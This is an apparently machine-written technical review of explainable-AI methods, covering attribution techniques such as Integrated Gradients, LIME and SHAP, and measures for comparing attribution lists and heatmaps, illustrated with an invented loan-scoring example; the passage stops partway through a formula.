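# Comparing and combining explanations of AI models

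## Why one prediction can have several explanations

An explanation of an AI model is a description, in numbers, words or marked regions of the input, of what one of the model's outputs depended on. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model and an input and return such a description. People need these methods because the most accurate models, particularly deep neural networks, contain too many learned numbers for anyone to find the reason for an output by reading them. Explanations can also be a legal requirement. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) cites the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and European data protection law as requiring a bank that refuses a loan to be able to give the customer a clear reason.

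A prediction can usually be explained in more than one way. The many explanation methods often disagree, different models can learn the same task, and a single input can combine a photograph, a paragraph and a table of figures. A user may therefore have several explanations and need to decide how similar they are, whether to merge them, and whether to trust any agreement between them.

### One refused loan in five forms

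Take a bank that scores applicants with a simple invented formula, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in current job

The bank lends to applicants who score 38 or more. The average applicant earns £40,000, owes £10,000, has been in the job for six years and scores 38. Another applicant earns £30,000, owes £14,000, has been in the job for seven years and scores 23, so the bank refuses the loan.

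| Form of explanation | The refusal in that form |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Income −10, debt −8, years in job +3 |
| Heatmap | Bright colour over the overdraft charges on a scanned bank statement |
| Rationale | Income and debt |
| Counterfactual | "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan." |
| Sentence | "We refused because your income is low for the debts you carry." |

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Here each number is the feature's weight times its distance from the average applicant's value, and the three add up to −15, the gap between 23 and 38. A heatmap is a feature attribution over the pixels or regions of an image, so the one in the table would come from a second bank model that reads scans. A rationale selects the important features without giving them numbers. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash,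 Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a common way to get a prediction from such a selection, which is to keep the selected features, reset the rest to reference values, and run the model. If we keep income and debt and reset job tenure to six years, the score is 20, which is still a refusal.

A counterfactual gives a change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed counterfactuals for explaining automated decisions, uses the same two incomes in its loan example. A debt of £6,500 would also have brought this applicant to 38, and so would twelve years in the job. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) asks for the minimum change that flips the decision, but this leaves open how to compare a pound of debt with a year of work. *Stop Explaining Black Box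 Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects that the applicant needs the change that is easiest for them, and a bank does not know which one that is. So even with one model, one input and one form of explanation, several answers can be true.

### How the methods compute attributions

The attributions for the bank's formula come directly from its weights. A deep network has no single weight for each feature, so each attribution method uses a different substitute.

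The oldest proxy for a pixel's importance in deep image classifiers is the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for a class, and took the size of that effect as the pixel's importance. This treats the network as linear near the image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) showed how this method fails, using a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

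Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline *x′*, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input *x*. For a model *F*, feature *i* receives

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

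Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that gradients fluctuate sharply when an image changes too slightly for a person to notice. Their method, *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer outputs many small grids, each recording how strongly some visual pattern appears in each part of the picture. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. The heatmap is 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks used in the paper.

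LIME needs no access to the model's internals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) remove random parts of the input, by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and record the model's output each time. They then fit a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

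SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Reveal the features one at a time, credit each with the change in the expected output when it arrives, and average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \left[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\right]$$

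*M* is the number of features, *R* an order, *S^R* the set of features that come before *i* in that order, and *v*(*S*) the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions that add up feature by feature and satisfy three conditions: the attributions sum to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution to the model rises. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if its samples have particular weights.

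Even so, a second method based on good axioms can give a different answer. Suppose a lender caps a loan at the smaller of the amount the applicant's income supports (1, in some unit) and the amount the collateral supports (3). The baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to these values. The income amount is always the smaller one along that line, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley value instead switches the amounts from zero to their actual values one at a time and averages over both orders. In either order, the cap rises from 0 to 1 only at the second switch, so each amount gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example in abstract form, call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

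The choice of baseline matters at least as much. The attribution in the table compares the applicant with the average applicant. If the baseline is instead a blank form with zeros everywhere, the attributions for the same refusal are income +30, debt −28 and years in job +21. Income changes from the strongest reason against the applicant to the strongest reason in favour. Both lists are correct, because the first explains why the score is below average and the second explains why it is 23 rather than zero.

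Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gets a score near zero, such as a black image, or a vector of zeros in place of a word. With a black baseline, a black pixel can never receive credit, because the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline. A black ball on a white background would therefore stay dark on the heatmap. Smilkov and colleagues describe this side effect for any map multiplied by the input. LIME represents missing features with a grey patch and SHAP uses an average over data, so comparing two methods often means comparing two baselines too.

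### Explaining the model and explaining the data

The Shapley formula also depends on a choice of *v*(*S*), the expected output when only some features are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result holds only once this function is fixed. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe the two main options. The observational version fills in the unknown features with values that usually accompany the known ones, while the interventional version fills them in regardless of what is known.

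Suppose a bank scores applicants on income alone, and an applicant's postcode reveals their income exactly. One applicant's income puts their score 10 points below average. The interventional Shapley values are −10 for income and 0 for postcode. In the observational version, whichever feature is revealed first determines the whole shortfall, so each gets −5, even though the bank's formula doesn't include postcode. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in US health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features that did not include body mass index, but body mass index still received observational credit because it correlated with those features. This credit looks like an error to someone asking which features the model uses, but it is useful to an auditor who suspects that a model has recovered a forbidden feature from correlated ones. The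 interventional version is also flawed, because it runs the model on combinations of values that could never occur.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the purpose is to understand the model itself, as for a loan applicant, or to use the model to learn about the world, as for a biologist studying a disease. They tested one case of each. For loans, they trained a model of default and simulated applicants resetting their features to the average, in the order that the Shapley values suggested. The interventional order lowered the predicted risk far more. This result is close to guaranteed, because in their model (a logistic regression) resetting a feature changes the log odds of default by exactly its interventional value. The biology test is more informative. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of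 1,000 genes, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the right way to turn a model into a game "a source of controversy".

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

When two explanations differ, the "right" one could be the more faithful or the more plausible, a distinction Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A system that learned to write reasons from human examples may write excellent ones that have no connection to the computation behind its decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness*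 (2023) repeats a related warning that a sound argument for an answer is not the same as an account of how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes it.

Plausibility can be measured easily by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't provide one, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot the model's errors even though every highlight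 would be a false explanation of its prediction.

Experiments on the model can be hard to interpret too. One can test a heatmap by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and seeing whether the score drops, but the score may drop only because the damaged image resembles nothing in the training data. A speckled heatmap is equally ambiguous, because the speckle may be noise from the method or the network may really depend on scattered pixels.

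Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information. Even though every weight in the loan formula is public, the formula has no single true attribution until someone specifies a baseline.

### Three situations

Perhaps most often, a prediction has several explanations because someone applied several methods to one model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who already used such tools at US technology and finance companies, and 22 said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction. Using several methods can provide a check, because all the explanations describe the same computation. If two differ, either one is inaccurate or the methods measure different things, for instance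 because they use different baselines. People may also merge explanations in the hope of getting a better estimate than any one gives alone, which is the reasoning behind SmoothGrad's average.

When there are several models for one task, however, two explanations can differ and both be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One of them, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. The explanations differed because the two models worked differently. Researchers call the set of models that perform almost equally well on a task its Rashomon set, and these models can still compute different functions. Merging explanations across the set can give a better estimate of which features matter for the task, which is what the biologist wants to know. A merged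 explanation is of little use to the loan applicant, because the bank uses only one model.

The remaining case is an input with several modalities, or types of data, such as image, text, sound or table. An application might contain a table of figures, a scanned bank statement and a letter. A heatmap over the scan and a set of highlighted words in the letter explain different parts of the input, so they are not rival answers, and a person wants a fuller account from them. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) lists what such an account has to cover, including which modality had the most influence, which features mattered within each, and how the model combines them. Different forms of explanation can also complete one another. Longo and colleagues mention a heatmap that marks a person's teeth as the evidence for "young adult". The heatmap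 doesn't show whether the whiteness or the smile counted, but a sentence could make that clear.

The hardest part of an output to explain is the interaction, which two inputs produce only together. For example, a letter in which an applicant blames an overdraft on a bank error should matter only if the bank statement shows an overdraft. Neither the heatmap of the statement nor the highlighted words in the letter can show that dependence on its own.

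## Measuring the similarity of two lists of feature importance

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, so a formula can score how similar two of them are. Researchers have not settled on one formula. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic tests of explanations, sorted the tests into 41 groups, and reported no consensus on which to use. The choice of formula matters because the same two lists can get a perfect score from one formula and zero from another.

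The two invented attributions below, A and B, show how this happens. Features are ranked by absolute value, so a strong negative contribution ranks high.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Rank in A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Rank in B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Both lists have features 1, 2 and 3 at the top. They differ in the order of the first two features, the order of the last two, and the signs of features 3 and 5.

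### Preparing the lists

Both attributions have to explain the same output. If a model has two classes whose probabilities add up to one, the Shapley values for "refuse" are those for "approve" with every sign reversed. Mixing up the classes, and so comparing A with a reversed B, turns a cosine similarity (defined below) of 0.65 into −0.65. Measures that rank features by absolute value do not change, so they cannot reveal the mistake.

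The two lists must also contain the same features. Most models receive a category such as occupation as a set of 0/1 columns, one per occupation, and an explanation method may score each column separately. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026), which compared repeated runs of SHAP on the same prediction, applied SHAP to the original table and treated the conversion into columns as part of the model. This gave occupation a single score and stopped SHAP from testing impossible applicants with two occupations at once.

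The comparison also depends on how signs are treated. Subhash and colleagues note that some methods give positive and negative values while others give only non-negative ones. Comparing lists from the two kinds of method requires dropping the signs, which can hide a conflict. Without signs, the cosine similarity of A and B rises from 0.65 to 0.93. Subhash and colleagues also define a ranking as the order from the largest value to the smallest. Under that definition, feature 2 would come last in both lists, although it is the strongest influence in B and the second strongest in A.

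The numbers may also be in different units, as with LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares of the model's output. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) avoids comparing LIME and SHAP values directly because LIME by default reports only ten features, which generally get higher scores than they would in a full list. Lists in different units can be rescaled by dividing each one by the sum of its absolute values, so that the absolute values add up to one, as they already do in A and B. This keeps signs, ranks and proportions but discards the total size of the values, so explanations of a 15-point shortfall and a 1-point shortfall may look identical. Two runs of the same method with the same baseline don't need rescaling, and Hwang and colleagues compared their SHAP values without it.

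Standardising, which subtracts a list's mean and divides by its standard deviation, is riskier because it moves the zero point. The refused loan applicant had attributions of −10 for income, −8 for debt and +3 for years in the job. Their mean is −5, and subtracting it gives −5, −3 and +8. Years in the job had the weakest influence on the score but now appears to have the strongest.

### Six measures based on interviews

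Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists and based their measures on what the interviewees meant by disagreement. Of the 25, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 21 called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information". They typically looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen counted opposite signs as disagreement, and 18 counted a different order among the top features. Sixteen also cared about the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision. Twenty-four said that the values from different methods are not directly comparable.

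Four of the resulting measures look only at the top-k features, the *k* features with the largest absolute values. Feature agreement is the fraction of these that the two lists share:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

*T_A* and *T_B* are the two top-k sets. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which applies the measures to text summarisation, writes this as

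$$\text{RankAgreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_A \cap T_B : r_A(i) = r_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

where *r_A*(*i*) is the rank of feature *i* in A. Sign agreement replaces the condition on rank with one on sign, and signed rank agreement requires both to match.

With *k* = 3, A and B share all three top features, so feature agreement is 1. Only feature 3 has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only features 1 and 2 have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 2/3. No feature matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.

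Rank agreement treats a small difference in a feature's rank the same as a large one. If the last of ten features moves to the top and the others keep their order, every feature has a new rank. Rank agreement is then 0 for any *k*, even though 36 of the 45 pairs of features are still in the same order.

The other two measures compare the order of any features the user selects, or of all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. For *d* features it is

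$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_A(i) - r_B(i))^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Four of the five features in the example differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order. The lists order two of the ten pairs differently (features 1 and 2, and features 4 and 5), so this score is also 0.8. Both measures ignore signs and treat a swap at the bottom of the list the same as a swap at the top.

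All six measures ignore the size of the attributions beyond what the ranks show. If one explanation gives three features 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and another gives the same features 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the pair gets a perfect score on all six. Yet one feature dominates the first explanation, while all three have nearly equal weight in the second. The interviews show why data scientists distrust comparing values across methods, but they don't show that such a difference is harmless to someone who acts on the explanation.

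### Other measures of order and overlap

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, all divided by the total number of pairs. For A and B this is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus one, so the two measures contain the same information on different scales.

The difference between Kendall and Spearman is more substantial. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall for individual explanations, because it is more sensitive to small local changes in order, and Spearman for overall trends. In a list of five, swapping two neighbours lowers Kendall to 0.8 but Spearman only to 0.9. Swapping the first and last features lowers Kendall to −0.4 and Spearman to −0.6, because Spearman squares the distance each feature moves. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*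 (2025) describes weighted versions of Kendall's measure in which a swap near the top lowers the score more than one further down.

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared top features by the number that appear in either top set. At *k* = 4, A and B share three of five features, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6, while their feature agreement is 0.75. When both sets have the same size, Jaccard equals *F*/(2 − *F*), where *F* is feature agreement. The two measures therefore put any group of comparisons in the same order, and reporting both adds no information. Jaccard is more useful when the two explanations select different numbers of features.

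Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids choosing a single *k*. It averages feature agreement over every depth of the list, with weights that shrink further down. In the form that Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, describe,

$$RBO = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{k-1} F_k$$

*F_k* is feature agreement at depth *k*, and *p*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights shrink with depth. For A and B, feature agreement at depths 1 to 5 is 0, 1, 1, 0.75 and 1, and it stays at 1 at greater depths because both lists are complete. RBO is 0.48 when *p* is 0.5, 0.77 when it is 0.8, and 0.88 when it is 0.9. A low *p* puts most of the weight on the top feature, where A and B differ.

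Attribution lists are usually short, so the way software ends the sum affects the score. If the sum stops at the fifth feature, two identical lists score only 0.41 when *p* is 0.9. Hwang and colleagues add a final term for the missing tail so that identical lists score 1. They set *p* to 1 − 1/*d*, which is 0.8 for five features.

### Measures that use the values

Cosine similarity treats the two lists as arrows in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

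$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i A_i B_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for lists in the same proportions and −1 for exact opposites. For A and B, it is 0.65. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows representing the lists, so a lower value means the lists are more similar. Here it is 0.44. Feature 3, with 0.15 in one list and −0.20 in the other, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the squared distance. Multiplying a whole list by a positive number changes the Euclidean distance but not the cosine similarity.

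Large attributions dominate both measures. For example, (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04) have a cosine similarity of 0.999, although the order of the last four features is reversed and Spearman's correlation is 0. Whether this counts as agreement depends on whether readers will use only the top feature or also the order of the others.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar pair for Pearson correlation, which is cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean. It also shows the opposite case, with a Pearson correlation of −0.83 and a Spearman correlation of 1.00. Those two lists have the same magnitudes but different signs, and the Spearman correlation ignores the signs because it ranks features by absolute value. Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted to train models whose explanations agree,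 and they put both correlations in the training objective because neither covered every kind of agreement.

### What unrelated lists would score

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what score two unrelated lists would get. Suppose that both explanations rank *d* features at random. Each feature in A's top *k* has a *k*/*d* chance of being in B's top *k*, so the two top-*k* lists share *k* × *k*/*d* features on average. Dividing by *k* gives an expected feature agreement of *k*/*d*. Each feature has a 1/*d* chance of having the same rank in both lists, so the expected rank agreement is 1/*d* for any *k*. If the signs are also random, they match half the time, so the expected sign agreement is *k*/(2*d*) and the expected signed rank agreement is 1/(2*d*).

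Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71, and the score cannot fall below 0.6, because two sets of five drawn from seven share at least three. Krishna and colleagues observed that the methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures. Chance alone would produce that pattern, since random rankings average 0.71 on feature agreement and 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, but 0.14 on rank agreement and 0 on rank correlation. For news articles, the researchers used the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text length, which gives a feature agreement of about 0.25 by chance. A feature agreement of 0.6 is therefore the lowest possible score on COMPAS but more than twice the chance level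 on the news data.

The table gives chance levels for the running example. "Unrelated" means that B's values are in random order with random signs.

| Measure | A and B | Unrelated lists, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, *k* = 3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Rank agreement, *k* = 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement, *k* = 3 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Signed rank agreement, *k* = 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Jaccard, *k* = 3 | 1 | 0.46 |
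| RBO, *p* = 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Kendall | 0.60 | 0 |
| Cosine | 0.65 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.44 | 0.73 (root mean square) |

The RBO of 0.77 is barely above chance, though it looks high. When the lists are short, even a score well above the average can be luck. Of the 120 possible orders of five features, eight have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 with any given order, so a random ranking scores that high one time in 15.

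Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, builds the correction into the measure. Her index subtracts the expected overlap from the observed one and divides by the largest possible excess:

$$\frac{|T_A \cap T_B| - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d}$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 on average for random ones. If there are seven features and two explanations share four of their top five, their feature agreement is 0.8 but their index is only 0.3. For A and B at *k* = 4, feature agreement is 0.75 and the index is −0.25, because random sets would overlap more on average.

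A cosine similarity of 0.3 is much better evidence that two lists are similar when the lists are long. The cosine of two random vectors typically has a size of about 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of features, which gives 0.45 for five features and 0.01 for 10,000. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) nevertheless rejects the measure for long lists, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Chance similarity is higher for methods that give only non-negative values, since their lists can never point in opposite directions. If the magnitudes follow the positive half of a bell curve, two long unrelated lists have a cosine of about 0.64.

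Two explanations of the same prediction can easily agree more than random lists do, so Hwang and colleagues use a more demanding reference for rankings, the Mallows model, which generates two rankings by randomly changing a common one. Each pair of features whose order is reversed from the common ranking multiplies the new ranking's probability by a factor, which they set between 0.3 and 0.5. For Euclidean distance, the reference is a set of random divisions of a fixed total among the features. In repeated SHAP runs for one neural network on a credit dataset with ten features, 49% of comparisons had a larger top-3 Jaccard distance (one minus the similarity) than the reference, and close to 0% had a larger Euclidean distance than its reference.

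That contrast supports their warning that small changes in value can hide large changes in rank, but part of the contrast may come from the references. The Euclidean reference assumes a total attribution of 0.4 for every prediction, so distances for a prediction with much smaller attributions could hardly exceed it. The Mallows factor is weak for a different reason, which is that Hwang and colleagues chose it to match the variation they had observed.

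### Ties

Two features tie when they have the same attribution, which is very common when a method reports only a few features and leaves the rest at zero. Suppose that a model has 100 features and two LIME explanations list ten each, one listing columns 1 to 10 and the other columns 11 to 20. The explanations share no features, but if the software breaks ties by column order, the 80 features that neither lists get the same ranks in both, and Spearman's correlation is about 0.99. Schwarzschild and colleagues give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy, which would lower the correlation here to −0.11.

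Corsi and Urbano found the same kind of inflation in search engine rankings when ties were broken by document number. They distinguish ties between items that are really equal from ties between items whose order is unknown. Features that the model never uses and that have Shapley values of exactly zero are really equal. Features that LIME leaves out of its top ten are tied only because the list stops there.

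For ties that represent uncertainty, Kendall's tau has two versions. Tau-a is the average score over all ways of breaking the ties, and suits a comparison with a reference ranking. Tau-b suits two rankings of equal standing, and corrects for the information that ties remove by leaving tied pairs out of the scaling:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - N_A)(N - N_B)}}$$

*C* is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists, *D* is the number in reverse order, *N* is the number of all pairs, and *N_A* and *N_B* are the numbers of tied pairs in A and B. If features 4 and 5 in B both had an absolute value of 0.10, eight pairs would be in the same order, one would be in reverse order and one would be tied. Tau-a would then be 0.70 and tau-b 0.74.

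### Correlated and interchangeable features

Every measure so far treats two features as either the same or unrelated. If one explanation attributes a prediction to annual income and the other to monthly salary, these measures count a complete mismatch, even though the two columns hold almost the same information. Splitting an attribution between correlated features can also make two lists disagree. In the earlier example of a postcode that reveals income, one version of the Shapley value gave income −10 and the other gave income and postcode −5 each. If debt contributed −7 in both, the top feature would be income in the first list and debt in the second. Adding up the attributions of correlated features before ranking removes this difference, but it also hides which of them the model uses.

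In text, the problem arises whenever one word replaces another. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient's description of heartburn in which "vomit" was changed to "puked" and "lot" to "lots". LIME's explanation of the diagnosis kept "heartburn" at the top and listed "puked" where "vomit" had been. The similarity of the two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across nine measures.

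They then searched for small rewordings that would push similarity below a threshold, using each measure to guide the search. On the symptom descriptions, with a threshold of 50%, the search succeeded for 98% of texts under Jaccard similarity and 2% under Jaccard weighted by attribution size. Their lowest score, 0.10, came from a measure they call Kendall's tau distance, but their formula counts positions at which the lists differ, not reversed pairs. For A and B, their formula would give a similarity of 0.2, while Kendall's tau gives 0.6. Their conclusion that Kendall is too sensitive to be useful therefore applies instead to position matching and, by extension, to rank agreement.

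*Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) modifies such measures to give partial credit for synonyms. In the position count, the penalty for a mismatch is one minus the two words' similarity in meaning, so replacing "vomit" with "puked" adds only a very small penalty. This is reasonable for judging whether a reader would take the same message from both explanations. The strict count is better for checking whether the model itself treats the words alike, since a difference between synonyms may be a real property of the model.

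### The choice of *k*

Feature agreement between A and B is 0 at *k* = 1, 1 at *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, and 0.75 at *k* = 4. It must be 1 at *k* = 5 because both lists then include all five features. A researcher who reports only one of these values can make the lists look identical or completely different, depending on the choice of *k*.

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) points out that a fixed *k* gives short sentences higher agreement, because agreement generally rises as *k* approaches the number of words. A fixed *k* can also select only one of two words with almost equal scores while including others that hardly matter. The paper proposes letting *k* vary with the explanation by selecting each word whose attribution is above the sentence's average and higher than that of both neighbours. On a task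 about whether one sentence follows from another, this selected an average of 4.5 words for a variant of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, compared with about four highlighted by human annotators.

The varying *k* raised agreement for Integrated Gradients and for gradients multiplied by the input compared with small fixed values, but it did not improve on a fixed *k* above five. The varying *k* also depends on the order of the words. The columns of a loan table have no natural order, yet reordering them would change which features count as peaks. The agreement score can also mislead, because it averages, over all selected words, the fraction of methods that selected each one, so two methods with no words in common still score 0.5.

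In a table, a simpler safeguard is to report feature agreement for every *k* next to its chance level, *k*/*d*. For A and B, the chance levels are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the lists agree more than expected by chance only at *k* = 2 and *k* = 3.

### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on how someone will use the explanations. If a bank sends refused applicants a letter with three reasons, sign agreement at *k* = 3 compares what the applicants will see, namely which features the letter lists and whether each counted for or against them. The order matters only if the letter presents the reasons as ranked. An analyst who wants to know whether salary outweighs credit score needs pairwise rank agreement on those two features, since including other features can only make the result less informative about that comparison.

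Two runs of one method with the same baseline give values in the same units, so Euclidean distance can show how far the values moved. It should be reported with a top-k measure, because features with close values easily swap ranks. Ranks and signs are safer for comparing different methods. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* checks the signs first and drops an explanation method if more than 15% of features have opposite signs in the two explanations. It then computes Kendall's tau only for the remaining methods. A and B have conflicting signs on two of five features, so they would fail this check despite their Spearman correlation of 0.8.

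RBO or a top-k measure works better for long lists whose lower ranks are mostly noise. If the lists omit most features, Jaccard or RBO is a better choice than Spearman, which would depend on how the software treats ties among the omitted features. Recent work often reports several measures. *MCIR* (2026) uses tau-b for the complete ranking and Jaccard for the top features. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses Spearman, Kendall and RBO to compare methods that score training documents instead of input features.

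That paper adds a test of whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method will rank higher. For each case, it draws 2,000 random pairs of documents, trains a predictor on 80% of them and tests it on the rest. The test can find a relationship that rank correlation understates, but it does not measure agreement. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings would get a perfect score, because the predictor could learn to reverse the order.

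## Measuring the similarity of two heatmaps

A heatmap is a list of numbers, one per pixel, so the measures for lists also apply to it. But those measures ignore the position of each feature. That is fine for a loan table, but in an image, neighbouring pixels usually show parts of the same object. If two heatmaps mark a dog's ear a few pixels apart, most people would call them similar, yet a pixel-by-pixel comparison may show no overlap.

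### A shifted square

Heatmap A is a grid of 8 by 8 pixels, with the value 1 in a 2 by 2 square near the left edge and 0 everywhere else. Three other heatmaps of the same size contain the same square, moved one, two or four columns to the right.

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. It is 4/64 for the one-column shift, because four pixels differ, and 8/64 for both the two-column and four-column shifts, because distance makes no difference once the squares stop overlapping. A blank heatmap differs from A in only four pixels, so by this measure it is more similar to A than the two-column shift is.

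Spearman's rank correlation has the same weakness. Researchers use an unsigned version, which ranks pixels by absolute value, and a signed version, which ranks them from the strongest evidence against the class to the strongest evidence for it. If a second heatmap has the same magnitudes as the first but random signs, the unsigned correlation is 1 and the signed one is about 0.

### Measures of overlap, distance and texture

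Intersection over union (IoU) turns each heatmap into a region by keeping only the pixels above a threshold, such as the top 20%. The score is the Jaccard similarity of the two regions. Two random selections of 20% of the pixels in a large picture score about 0.11. IoU ignores small differences in brightness within the regions, but it drops to 0 when the regions don't overlap.

Earth mover's distance accounts for how far apart the highlights in two heatmaps are. It treats one heatmap as piles of earth and finds the least work, measured as amount times distance moved, needed to rearrange them into the other. If the values in each heatmap add up to one, shifting a heatmap by 1, 2 or 4 pixels gives distances of 1, 2 and 4 pixels. The measure is slow to compute and needs non-negative values. Blurring both heatmaps so that nearby highlights overlap is faster, but the score then depends on the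 amount of blur.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from research on image quality, compares small windows of the two heatmaps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, give the score of one window as *L* × *S*, where

$$L = \frac{c_1 + 2 m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \quad\text{and}\quad S = \frac{c_2 + 2 v_{AB}}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

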